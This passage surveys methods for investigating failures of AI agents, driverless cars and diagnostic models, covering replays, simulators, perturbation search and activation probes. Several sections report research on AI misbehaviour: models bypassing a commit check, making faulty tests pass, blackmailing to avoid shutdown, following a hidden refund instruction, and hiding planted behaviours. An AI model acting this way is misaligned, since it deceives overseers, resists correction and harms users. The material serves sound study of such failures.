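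In one of the 62 failures, an agent had handled a customer's claim for late deliveries, and the automatic check faulted its email to the customer. Seven of the models rewrote that email, and the agent then succeeded in five of five reruns, against one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which worked in three of five reruns, against none of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step before the email, and the agent failed all five reruns, although it succeeded in three of five placebo reruns.

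Five reruns on each side support only a cautious conclusion. If a change makes no difference and three of the ten runs succeed anyway, all three successes will be on the changed side one time in 12. The corresponding chance for the email result, five successes against one, is one in 42. An investigator who tries a dozen changes should therefore expect one or two to look promising by luck, and should repeat the winning comparison with fresh runs.

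Using the same random disturbances in each rerun can make the comparison more precise. A robot may fail because it chose the wrong action, or because its gripper slipped during the right one. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) restore a simulated robot to the moment of a suspected mistake and try different actions from there. They draw the disturbances once and apply them to every alternative, so no action faces easier conditions than the others. This is harder with language models because, as Shah points out, the texts soon diverge after a change, and there are no longer matching steps that could be given the same random draws.

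Changing an agent's history takes care. Suppose an agent deleted the wrong file and later reported that everything was fine. If the investigator removes the deletion from the conversation but leaves the file missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that an investigator who wants to test the mistake's whole effect must either restart the run from before it happened or change the history and the environment together. Removing text also shortens the conversation, which could itself affect the agent. One solution is a control run that replaces the removed text with harmless text of the same length.

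Luan and colleagues tested targeted changes on the SymTrace failures. Rerunning the whole task unchanged repaired 6.90% of them within three attempts. A single targeted change, which sent the agents back to a suspicious step with an instruction about what had gone wrong, repaired 20.15%. One intervention at a random step repaired only 3.73%, which suggests that going back to just any step doesn't explain the improvement. Because the targeted method both chose the step and supplied the instruction, we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment also had no placebo rerun at the same step.

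### A repair need not identify the cause

The late-delivery case had two successful repairs at different steps, and they can't both be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give a simpler example. An agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the amount at step 40. The second repair prevents the harm in this case but leaves the agent just as likely to skip the policy next time.

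Shah's method tries to find the step where the agent became committed to the failure. It keeps the actions before a given step, lets the agent choose again at that step, and runs the task forward many times. If the failure rate changes, the choice at that step may have mattered. But choosing again at an early step also means choosing again at every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which the confidence interval for the effect of choosing again excludes zero.

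Suppose a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Someone reading the transcript would notice the refund call, but by then the agent is only carrying out its decision. If making the agent choose again at the call doesn't change the outcome, but making it choose again at the decision does, the method selects the decision. That doesn't show the decision was the only cause, since the hidden instruction was there too.

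Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so a test that corrects one step at a time assigns nearly all the blame to each. Shah instead divides the blame by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of steps, which gives the step's Shapley value. In a simulation where two steps were equally responsible, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has validated it only on small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

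A rerun can succeed without correcting anything. In one SymTrace task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages they retrieved did not contain the weather data. In a full rerun, the agents again could not get the data, but they answered 30%, based on what they called general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted this answer and counted the failure as repaired.

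### Replaying a drive

A car's recording contains only what its sensors could see along the path it drove. As long as the car's movements stay the same, engineers can feed the recording to the software and check whether it misses the pedestrian again. They can also feed it to a newer version and see whether that version starts to brake. But if the car brakes, it falls behind the positions where the later images were recorded. The next image then shows the pedestrian closer than the braking car would see them, and the error grows with each frame.

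If the car leaves its recorded path in a rerun, a simulator has to generate what its cameras and lidar would have picked up. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by turning the recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene. The generated data become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path, but there is no obvious point at which they become unusable, so the researchers set a limit based on how well the driving software could still detect objects. They trusted the images as long as the detection score stayed at 90% or more of its value on the recorded path. The limit was 3 metres to the side for one driving system and 2 metres for another. The car's direction also had to stay within 10 degrees of the original.

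Simulated images differ from real ones even on the recorded path, and those limits don't account for this difference. One system's detection score there was 0.265 with simulated images and 0.380 with real ones, so a simulated car might miss a pedestrian that the real car would have seen.

A second problem is that in *log replay*, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car now slows down, the vehicle behind will hit it, although a real driver would probably have braked. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) collects cases in which the car's new path would cause a collision or near miss under log replay, to test simulations in which other road users react.

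Li and colleagues measured the problem with four driving systems in 656 pairs of simulated drives. Under log replay, 195 drives included a collision that was not the tested car's fault, nearly all of them rear-end collisions. When the other vehicles could react, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, but that difference could be due to chance. An investigator who used log replay to test whether earlier braking would have prevented a crash might conclude that it would only have caused a different one. Reactive traffic avoids that error, but Li and colleagues did not test whether their simulated drivers behave like real ones.

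The appearance of other vehicles can change the result too. *RECAST* (2026) kept the driving software the same and changed how the simulator drew another vehicle, and the software's safety results changed. The choice of simulator also matters. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators, and the system failed in two and passed in the third.

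Some simulators can give different results when the same drive is repeated unchanged. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that this could happen in a third of driving scenarios in the widely used simulator CARLA. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such differences partly to small variations in computing time and communication delays. In AETHER, repeating a drive unchanged altered whether there was a collision in roughly 5–10% of cases. A single simulated drive in which the new software avoids the crash is therefore weak evidence. The investigator needs several placebo reruns with the original software in the same simulator.

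A simulator can miss a real failure, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce failures that don't occur in reality, which they call false alarms. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Although 94% reported some measurement or validation, only 61 studies used more than one family of measures, such as image quality, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even if a simulator's images are realistic, a car may make different decisions there than on the road.

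A more direct approach is to run the same driving software in simulation and in the real world and compare its behavior. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared steering angle, lane position and sideways acceleration in the CARLA simulator and in road tests. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small physical vehicle and its digital copy to compare pure simulation, real driving and two mixtures of them. Sensing was more realistic in the mixed-reality setup than in pure simulation, without a loss of safety or control.

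After a crash, the most relevant test of a simulator is whether it can reproduce that crash. The investigator simulates the original drive and checks whether the car detects the same objects, steers the same way and brakes at the same moment as in the record. If it doesn't, the simulator is not yet good enough to test a change. Even a match shows only that the simulator works on the recorded path, and what the car would have seen from a different path is still a prediction.

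### Rerunning a diagnostic model

Suppose a fixed network that marks suspected tumours misses one on a scan. Given the same image again, it will repeat the mistake whether it misses this type of tumour in every patient or missed this one only because of an odd speck on the image. An identical rerun therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence about whether the defect is systematic.

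An unchanged rerun is still worth doing once to check the record. A different answer could mean that the hospital has updated the software or saved a compressed copy of the image instead of the original.

The useful experiments change something that affects many patients' images, such as the software that usually resizes each image and adjusts its brightness before the model receives it. If the model finds the tumour when the investigator uses the previous version of that software, the new version may be affecting everyone whose images pass through it. The investigator can test a new version of the model the same way, by running the old and new models on the original file.

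The scanner is harder to change. In another scan, the patient will be in a different position and the tumour may have grown since the first. An X-ray or CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation. If the hospital still has the original measurements from a CT scan, it may be able to build a new image from them with different settings. That tests the scanner's image processing but not its detectors.

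These tests also need a control, because exporting an image and loading it into a test system can alter it. The control should be the original image, put through the same steps with the original settings. It also helps to compare the raw scores, because a very small change in the score can reverse the diagnosis. If the model reports a tumour at 0.50 or above, a change that moves the score from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a negative result into a positive one.

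### What a replay says about other cases

Suppose an agent issues the wrong refund in nine of ten placebo reruns, but in none of ten reruns where it first reads a memo about a postal strike. This is strong evidence that, for this customer and this request, the failure depends on the memo being missing. To test whether a missing memo is enough to cause the failure elsewhere, the investigator can remove the memo from a similar request that went well. If the agent then fails, the explanation covers at least two situations.

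Neither result shows how many customers are affected. The ten reruns would look the same whether the memo affects half of all refunds or only orders from one week in March, so finding out requires looking at other cases.

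## Searching nearby cases for more failures

A *perturbation search* tests many variations of the incident to find the range of cases in which the system fails. That range determines how many other people are likely to encounter the same failure.

The idea of a failure region is older than modern machine learning. In 1988, Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed that a program could recover from a failure by trying again with slightly different but equivalent data. Whether this works depends on the region's size and shape, because a small change will usually move the input out of a tiny region but not a large one. An investigator can make the same small changes to measure the region.

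### Mapping the region

Suppose a driverless car failed to brake for a pedestrian at dusk, and its engineers can reproduce the failure in a simulator. They first choose which factors to vary, such as the light, the pedestrian's clothing and speed, and dirt on the camera. Replays that changed one factor at a time may already have shown that some of these matter. The engineers should also vary factors together, because dark clothing may cause a failure only in poor light.

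Each factor then needs a plausible range. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, took some of their ranges from lidar makers' specifications. They moved points in recorded scans by less than 2 centimetres, which is within a working sensor's normal error. This changed the number of obstacles detected by up to 17.5% in tests of five detection models, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving software. Other ranges were closer to guesses. They removed 60% of the points on an obstacle to imitate a change from white to black paint, but could not find measurements of how many points each colour and material really loses. Failures that appear only in a guessed range deserve less weight.

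Testing every combination of ten values for each of five factors would take 100,000 tests. A random sample takes fewer, and the share that fail is a fair estimate of the share of the tested range where the car fails. An optimiser uses earlier results to choose the next test, for example by moving towards cases where the car stopped closest to the pedestrian. It usually finds failures sooner, but the share of its tests that fail mostly reflects how well it searches, so it is a poor estimate of how common failures are across the range.

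After enough runs, the engineers can estimate a failure rate for each set of conditions and weight it by how often the car meets those conditions in use. The figures below are invented and cover only crossings in which a pedestrian steps out close to the car.

| Conditions | Share of real close crossings | Failure rate in simulation | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, dark clothing (the incident) | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |
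| Dusk, light clothing | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Night, dark clothing | 6% | 5% | 0.30% |
| Everything else | 91% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.75%. Night crossings by people in dark clothing account for nearly as many failures as the conditions of the incident. The car fails much less often in those crossings, but they are six times as common. A repair that worked only at dusk would leave about 41% of the failures.

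When the factors vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum:

P(failure) = ∫ *q(x)* *p(x)* d*x*

Here *x* stands for the values of all the factors, and *p(x)* and *q(x)* mean the same as before. Integrating over only the failure region gives that region's contribution to the total.

The weights can also be wrong. If the engineers use the car's own detections to estimate how often people cross in dark clothing, they will undercount the pedestrians the car tends to miss.

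### Testing rare conditions more often

Testers can draw simulated scenarios from the natural distribution of traffic, but dangerous ones then come up too rarely. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes *importance sampling* as a way to speed this up. The tester deliberately draws rare conditions more often, then corrects for having done so. If *g(x)* is how often the tester draws situation *x*, each failure counts with the weight *p(x)*/*g(x)*:

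estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *p(x)*/*g(x)* over the tests that failed

Suppose one crossing in 10,000 has both a wet road and a low sun behind the pedestrian, and the engineers draw half of their 1,000 tests from these crossings. A failure in one of these 500 tests has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, while a failure in any other test has a weight of about 2. If 100 of the 500 fail and none of the other tests do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000 crossings. Sampling from ordinary traffic would take about five million tests to find 100 failures.

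That estimate measures the contribution of the low-sun crossings quite well, but it rests on little evidence about the rest of driving. By the rule of three, 500 clean tests in the other crossings rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. A single failure in those tests would have added 0.2 percentage points and made the total about a hundred times higher.

### Searching for the most likely failure

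*Adaptive stress testing* is designed to find the most likely way for a failure to happen, which engineers may want to know as well as how often failures happen. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues first used the method on software that warns pilots of collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give the example of a car that starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, while a pedestrian walks towards the same crosswalk. A program that learns by trial and error controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, and a smaller one at every step for choosing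 an improbable disturbance. The step penalties follow the logarithm of probability, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the most likely collision gets the best score.

For example, a collision that needs three disturbances with a 10% chance each has a probability of 0.1%. Another needs one disturbance with a 1% chance and two with a 90% chance, for a probability of 0.81%. The second gets the better score even though it includes the least likely single disturbance.

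After a crash that involved a strange sequence of events, a search of nearby cases may find a much more ordinary sequence that ends the same way. The strangeness of the original crash is then no reason to call it a one-off.

Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure is more likely than the most likely one, so the probability of that failure is an upper bound for each of the others. But many unlikely failures can add up to a large total probability, and the bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local maximum, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

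Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find collisions no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type of collision repeatedly. If a pedestrian jumps out one metre ahead of the car, the resulting crash is not evidence of a defect in the software. When the researchers built knowledge of driving into the reward, the search found a wider variety of failures.

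### Checking outputs without knowing the right answer

A search can produce thousands of outputs, and somebody has to decide which are wrong. *Metamorphic testing* avoids part of this work by checking whether two outputs are consistent. For example, a tester may not know how many obstacles a lidar scan contains, but adding a speck of dust far from the road should not make the system miss an obstacle it detected before.

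Pham and colleagues describe how Zhou and Sun used this principle to test Apollo's obstacle detection. Zhou and Sun added lidar points outside the software's "region of interest", the drivable area that Apollo takes from its map. In each of three experiments, they compared the number of obstacles Apollo detected in 1,000 recorded frames before and after adding the points.

| Random points added | Frames with fewer obstacles afterwards | Share of 1,000 frames |
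|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was 1% or less. In one frame, adding 10 points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. Apollo's developers confirmed the error and suggested training the model on altered data.

The counts may understate the number of inconsistent frames, because the total stayed the same if one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. On the other hand, some of the lost obstacles could have been false detections. The test also left out the software that tracks objects from frame to frame, which might have compensated when an obstacle was briefly missed. The experiment still shows that the weakness was systematic, because it appeared in many frames unrelated to any incident, but it does not measure the share of real drives in which a pedestrian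 would go undetected.

The same principle works for medical images. If a model has missed a tumour, the investigator can rotate the image by two degrees, shift it slightly as if the patient had been positioned differently, or add the graininess that a lower X-ray dose would produce. None of these changes removes the tumour, so the model should find it in every version. If the model finds the tumour after a small rotation, the miss depended on the exact positioning. If it misses the tumour in every version, the failure covers at least the range of changes tested. A mirror image would be a poor test for a chest scan, because it puts the heart on the wrong side.

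To test nearby cases that differ in scanner, hospital or patient group, an investigator needs stored scans of other people with confirmed tumours of similar size and type. Editing the original image can't reliably show what another scanner would have recorded or how another patient's scan would look. Hospitals differ in several ways at once, including their equipment, settings, patients and how staff position them. The investigator can partly separate the effects of these differences by comparing two scanner models within one hospital, then the same scanner model at two hospitals.

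Results from small patient groups can easily mislead. Suppose the model normally misses 10% of such tumours but misses 6 of 20 in women under 40. Chance alone would produce six or more misses in a group of that size only about 1% of the time. But an investigator who checks eight such groups has about a 9% chance of finding at least one result like this, even if the model's miss rate is the same in all of them. Testing the suspected group again on fresh scans, without the original incident, guards against this error.

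### Varying an agent's circumstances

For a language-model agent, the factors to vary are usually the wording of the instructions, the contents of files and the difficulty of the task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers asked the model to set up an automatic check on a code library and then commit its changes (save them to the project's history). The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by working around the block without fixing all the errors.

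The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding work. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to avoid, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. They also tested whether the model believed that the errors should stay. When they described the situation as someone else's, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, concludes that the model had a real disposition towards actions that took less effort.

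The smooth decline is more useful to an investigator than the 13% figure. It makes chance a poor explanation for the failure, and it gives reason to expect the same agent to take shortcuts on other tedious tasks. That expectation still needs testing, because the experiment only tested variations of one task.

The researchers were less sure whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. When they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating. This is only weak evidence that it didn't know, because it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

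Changing one factor at a time can miss part of the region where a failure occurs. In *Why did my model do that?*, a related model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve an email asking investors for money. A legal file revealed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this in the email without being asked. Replacing the legal file with a harmless one reduced the rate to 0%, so something in the original file was responsible.

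Removing the ethically troubling details lowered the rate only to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of the suspected reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did after they had removed several other suspected reasons. A tester who had changed only the country would have concluded that it was irrelevant. The model also disclosed the concerns far more often in emails to the company's board (88%) than in those to landlords (11%).

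An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on a single instruction in its prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated situations where harmful actions would help them reach their goals. In one, Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and tried to prevent it by blackmail in 96% of runs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a later blackmail test in which Hopman and colleagues varied the prompt given to Claude Opus 4.1. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

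The instruction clearly had a large effect, but the behaviour did not depend entirely on it. The 86% rate applies only to deployments with a similar instruction, and even the 18% rate comes from a scenario that researchers designed to elicit blackmail. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Results like these also apply to only one version of a model. *From 8B to frontier* tested 22 models with five kinds of instruction and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely fixed the problem in their newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but has found other concerning behaviours by exploring a broad range of simulated deployments. Success on the original test therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped failing in all the nearby cases.

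Two models that fail in the same situation can differ widely in which other situations make them fail. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents a programming task in which one test contradicted the specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs by writing code that made the faulty test pass. Kimi K3 did so in 57 of 60 runs, but in only 26 of 60 when the researchers added a "guardian" cue, named after the criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. A single incident would often have hinted at a difference between the models, because Kimi K3 explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. But the researchers had to vary the circumstances to find that the cue reduced cheating by Kimi K3 and not by Gemini 3.6 Flash.

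### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A search may find only low failure rates in a few thousand tests, while the deployed system handles millions of requests. Jones and colleagues try to bridge this gap. They call a query's *q(x)* its *elicitation probability*, and they found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger.

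Let *pₙ* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*, a transformed version of it lies on a straight line:

−log(−log *pₙ*) = *c* + *k* log *n*

The researchers estimate *c* and *k* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies log *pₙ* by the same fraction. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The logarithm of 1% is two-thirds of the logarithm of 0.1%. Multiplying by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase forecasts 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

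Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

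Most of these forecasts used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

An investigator could use the method on past requests of the same kind as the one that failed. It would not work on variations that an optimiser had picked for being likely to fail, because the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. With only ten scores, chance can also change the slope of the line.

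Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* compares the versions of a model before and after an update and exaggerates the difference between their predictions while generating text. A behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then show up within far fewer samples. This is a good way to discover that an update has introduced a rare failure, but the failure rate in the amplified model is not the rate users will experience.

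### Why finding another failure may prove little

A determined search will find some failure near almost any input. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and the Apollo test found inconsistencies even when the changes weren't carefully chosen. If every correct result has a failure close by, finding one close to the incident is no sign of a special defect. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that optimised searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

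The objection applies to a report that more failures were found, if the report gives no other details. How serious the objection is depends on how the investigator searched. The investigator can measure the effect of the search by repeating it, with the same number of tests and the same plausible ranges, around cases that the system handled correctly.

Suppose 60 of 200 variations of the incident fail. The investigator then tests 200 variations of each of 20 successful cases, and 19 of those cases have at least one variation that fails. Finding at least one failure near the incident is then almost no evidence of a systematic defect, because its likelihood ratio is at most about 1.05 (1/0.95). But if none of the successful cases had more than 8 failures, the incident's 60 is unusually high. If its surroundings were no different from those of the 20 successes, it would have had only a 1 in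 21 chance of ranking worst.

The comparison works only if the successful cases were about as difficult as the incident. A car that stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian has succeeded, but it would have hit the pedestrian on a slightly wetter road. Almost any incident would look bad next to an easy success on an empty street. For driving, it also helps to estimate whether an attentive human could have avoided each simulated crash, to filter out many of the failures that Corso and colleagues found unhelpful.

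The size of the region where the system fails matters more than the number of failures found. Sixty failures could all come from shifting one pixel in slightly different ways, or from a system that misses every pedestrian in a dark coat between sunset and nightfall. A useful report includes the range of each factor over which the system fails, how often it fails within those ranges, and what share of real use falls within them. It also includes how the investigator chose the tests, because 60 failures found by an optimiser are much weaker evidence of a widespread defect than 60 from a random sample.

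### Why finding nothing may prove little

A failure region can cover a sizeable part of each factor's range and still be hard to find by random testing. If the system fails only when each of six factors falls within a particular tenth of its range, the region fills one millionth of the space. Ruling out a region of that size with 95% confidence would take about three million random tests without a failure. Starting close to the incident makes the search much easier, provided that the investigator varies the right factors and keeps the others as they were.

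More tests don't help if they leave out the factor that triggers the failure. For example, rewording requests in fresh sessions could not have exposed the Claude Code bug described earlier, which occurred only after a long idle period. The form of the test can also hide a failure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* presented models with 200 written dilemmas before the programming task. Kimi K3 chose the shortcut in none of the dilemmas but then cheated in 69% of its programming runs.

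Investigators can estimate how often a search misses defects by testing it on systems with known ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and does not disclose it when asked directly. If a search method finds 60% of planted defects similar to the suspected one, and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy systems, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which roughly halves the odds of a systematic defect. This calculation assumes that the real defect is about as hard to find as the planted ones, which nobody can check in advance.

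Even a thorough search covers only the version of the system that was tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) demonstrated that a language model can pass all the standard tests of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. These were deliberate demonstrations, so they don't show how often ordinary updates do this. Still, an investigator should repeat at least the most informative tests whenever the developer changes the model.

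## Examining the model's internal representations

A perturbation search shows where a system fails but not why. Part of the explanation may lie in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. An investigator who studies them hopes to find a mechanism, an account of how the model arrived at the failure. A mechanism may predict failures in situations nobody has thought to test. Even without a full mechanism, the investigator may still find a signature, a pattern in the activations to look for in other cases.

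Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian or Arabic, which looks like a one-off failure when seen once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines five of these transcripts, each with a different language. The model's activations represented the language it would switch to well before it answered, and often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Retraining without these examples would test this explanation directly, but finding them already makes chance a poor explanation.

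An investigator can study a failure this way even if it never happens again. Running the recorded text or image through the same weights reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. But this requires access to the weights, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

### Four ways to read activations

| Method | Input | Output | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
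| Linear probe | Activations from cases labelled as failures or successes | A score for each new case | The information is present in a simple form |
| Activation patching | Two closely matched runs with different results | The change in the result when activations from one run replace those in the other | The model uses what is stored at that place |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large number of inputs | A short list of active "features" for each input | Certain concepts may be present |
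| Natural-language readout | Activations, sometimes with a question | A description or answer in words | A hypothesis that needs another test |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that failures score higher than successes. The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

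After one incident, there is only one failure to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to get, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They also had a language model generate more spam. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or more made the probes worse. The cause of an agent's failure may be a less simple concept for a language model than spam.

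Activation patching is an experiment on the model. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied it to the small, old language model GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Munigety ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, copied activations from one run into the other at a single place, and measured how far the answer moved:

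recovery = (patched result − unpatched result) / (result in the source run − unpatched result)

A recovery of 1 means the copied activations account for the whole difference between the runs. One of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, gave a recovery of 1.02 by itself. The experiment is easy to interpret because the two sentences match word for word.

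A single number in a model's activations often helps represent several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most, but the names can suggest more certainty than is justified. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values. The partly random versions came within 3–8% of the trained ones at identifying concepts from several features at once.

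Natural-language readouts are the easiest to use and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. In the system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards good reconstruction. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the text, but their general themes and the claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a related tool that lets an investigator ask questions about the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how such a tool can have blind spots for particular concepts, so its failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

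A correct description may also come from the describing model's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier readout methods on factual questions about the model's input. The better method averaged 64% with one model and 61% with another. The same two models scored 64% and 68% when they saw only the original text and no activations.

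### Present, used and causal

Suppose an agent deletes a company's live database, and a probe finds that its activations encoded the idea "this is a test system". There are three possible claims about this finding:

- The information was present in the activations.
- The model used it, so changing it would change what the agent does.
- Its use causes this kind of failure, so correcting it would prevent such deletions in this incident and in others like it.

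A probe, feature or readout can support only the first claim. The other two need an intervention, such as patching the activations, removing a feature, or *steering* (adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs).

Even the first claim can be trivial, because a model's activations contain much of the information in its prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections they were trained on, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. On two unfamiliar collections, the probes recognised at most 43% of the harmful requests. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless without changing their form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The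 probes still classified most of these as harmful, because they had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

A text-only classifier is therefore a sensible first comparison, though how closely it matches a probe varies by topic. For detecting flattery, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the text-only classifier's AUC came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probe's. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone gave an AUC of at least 0.90 on toxic language and jailbreaks, but activations added much more for judging sentiment. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probe clearly beat a classifier based on word statistics. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that before the model reasoned about whether to intervene, probes predicted its decision only slightly better than the prompt text did. Probes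 used after the reasoning did far better, so only they had detected information that the model had produced itself.

More elaborate tools don't necessarily do better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with logistic regression and other standard methods on 113 datasets. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods did not consistently improve results, even when examples were few or one class was rare, as is the case after an incident, so an investigator loses little by starting with the simplest probe.

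A model can represent information internally without that information determining its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Both numbers were represented in its activations, so a probe for "492" would have detected it without explaining why the model answered 491. An analysis of how features influenced the answer indicated that the model relied more on a result it had worked out before calling the tool.

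Munigety's experiment shows the same gap for features. Some features responded very strongly to one name, and removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name. But removing fifteen such features at once left the model correct on 98% of the test sentences, so they were not necessary for the task. The most selective features also tended to have less effect on the answer. This was one small model on one artificial task, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the feature most active during an incident caused it.

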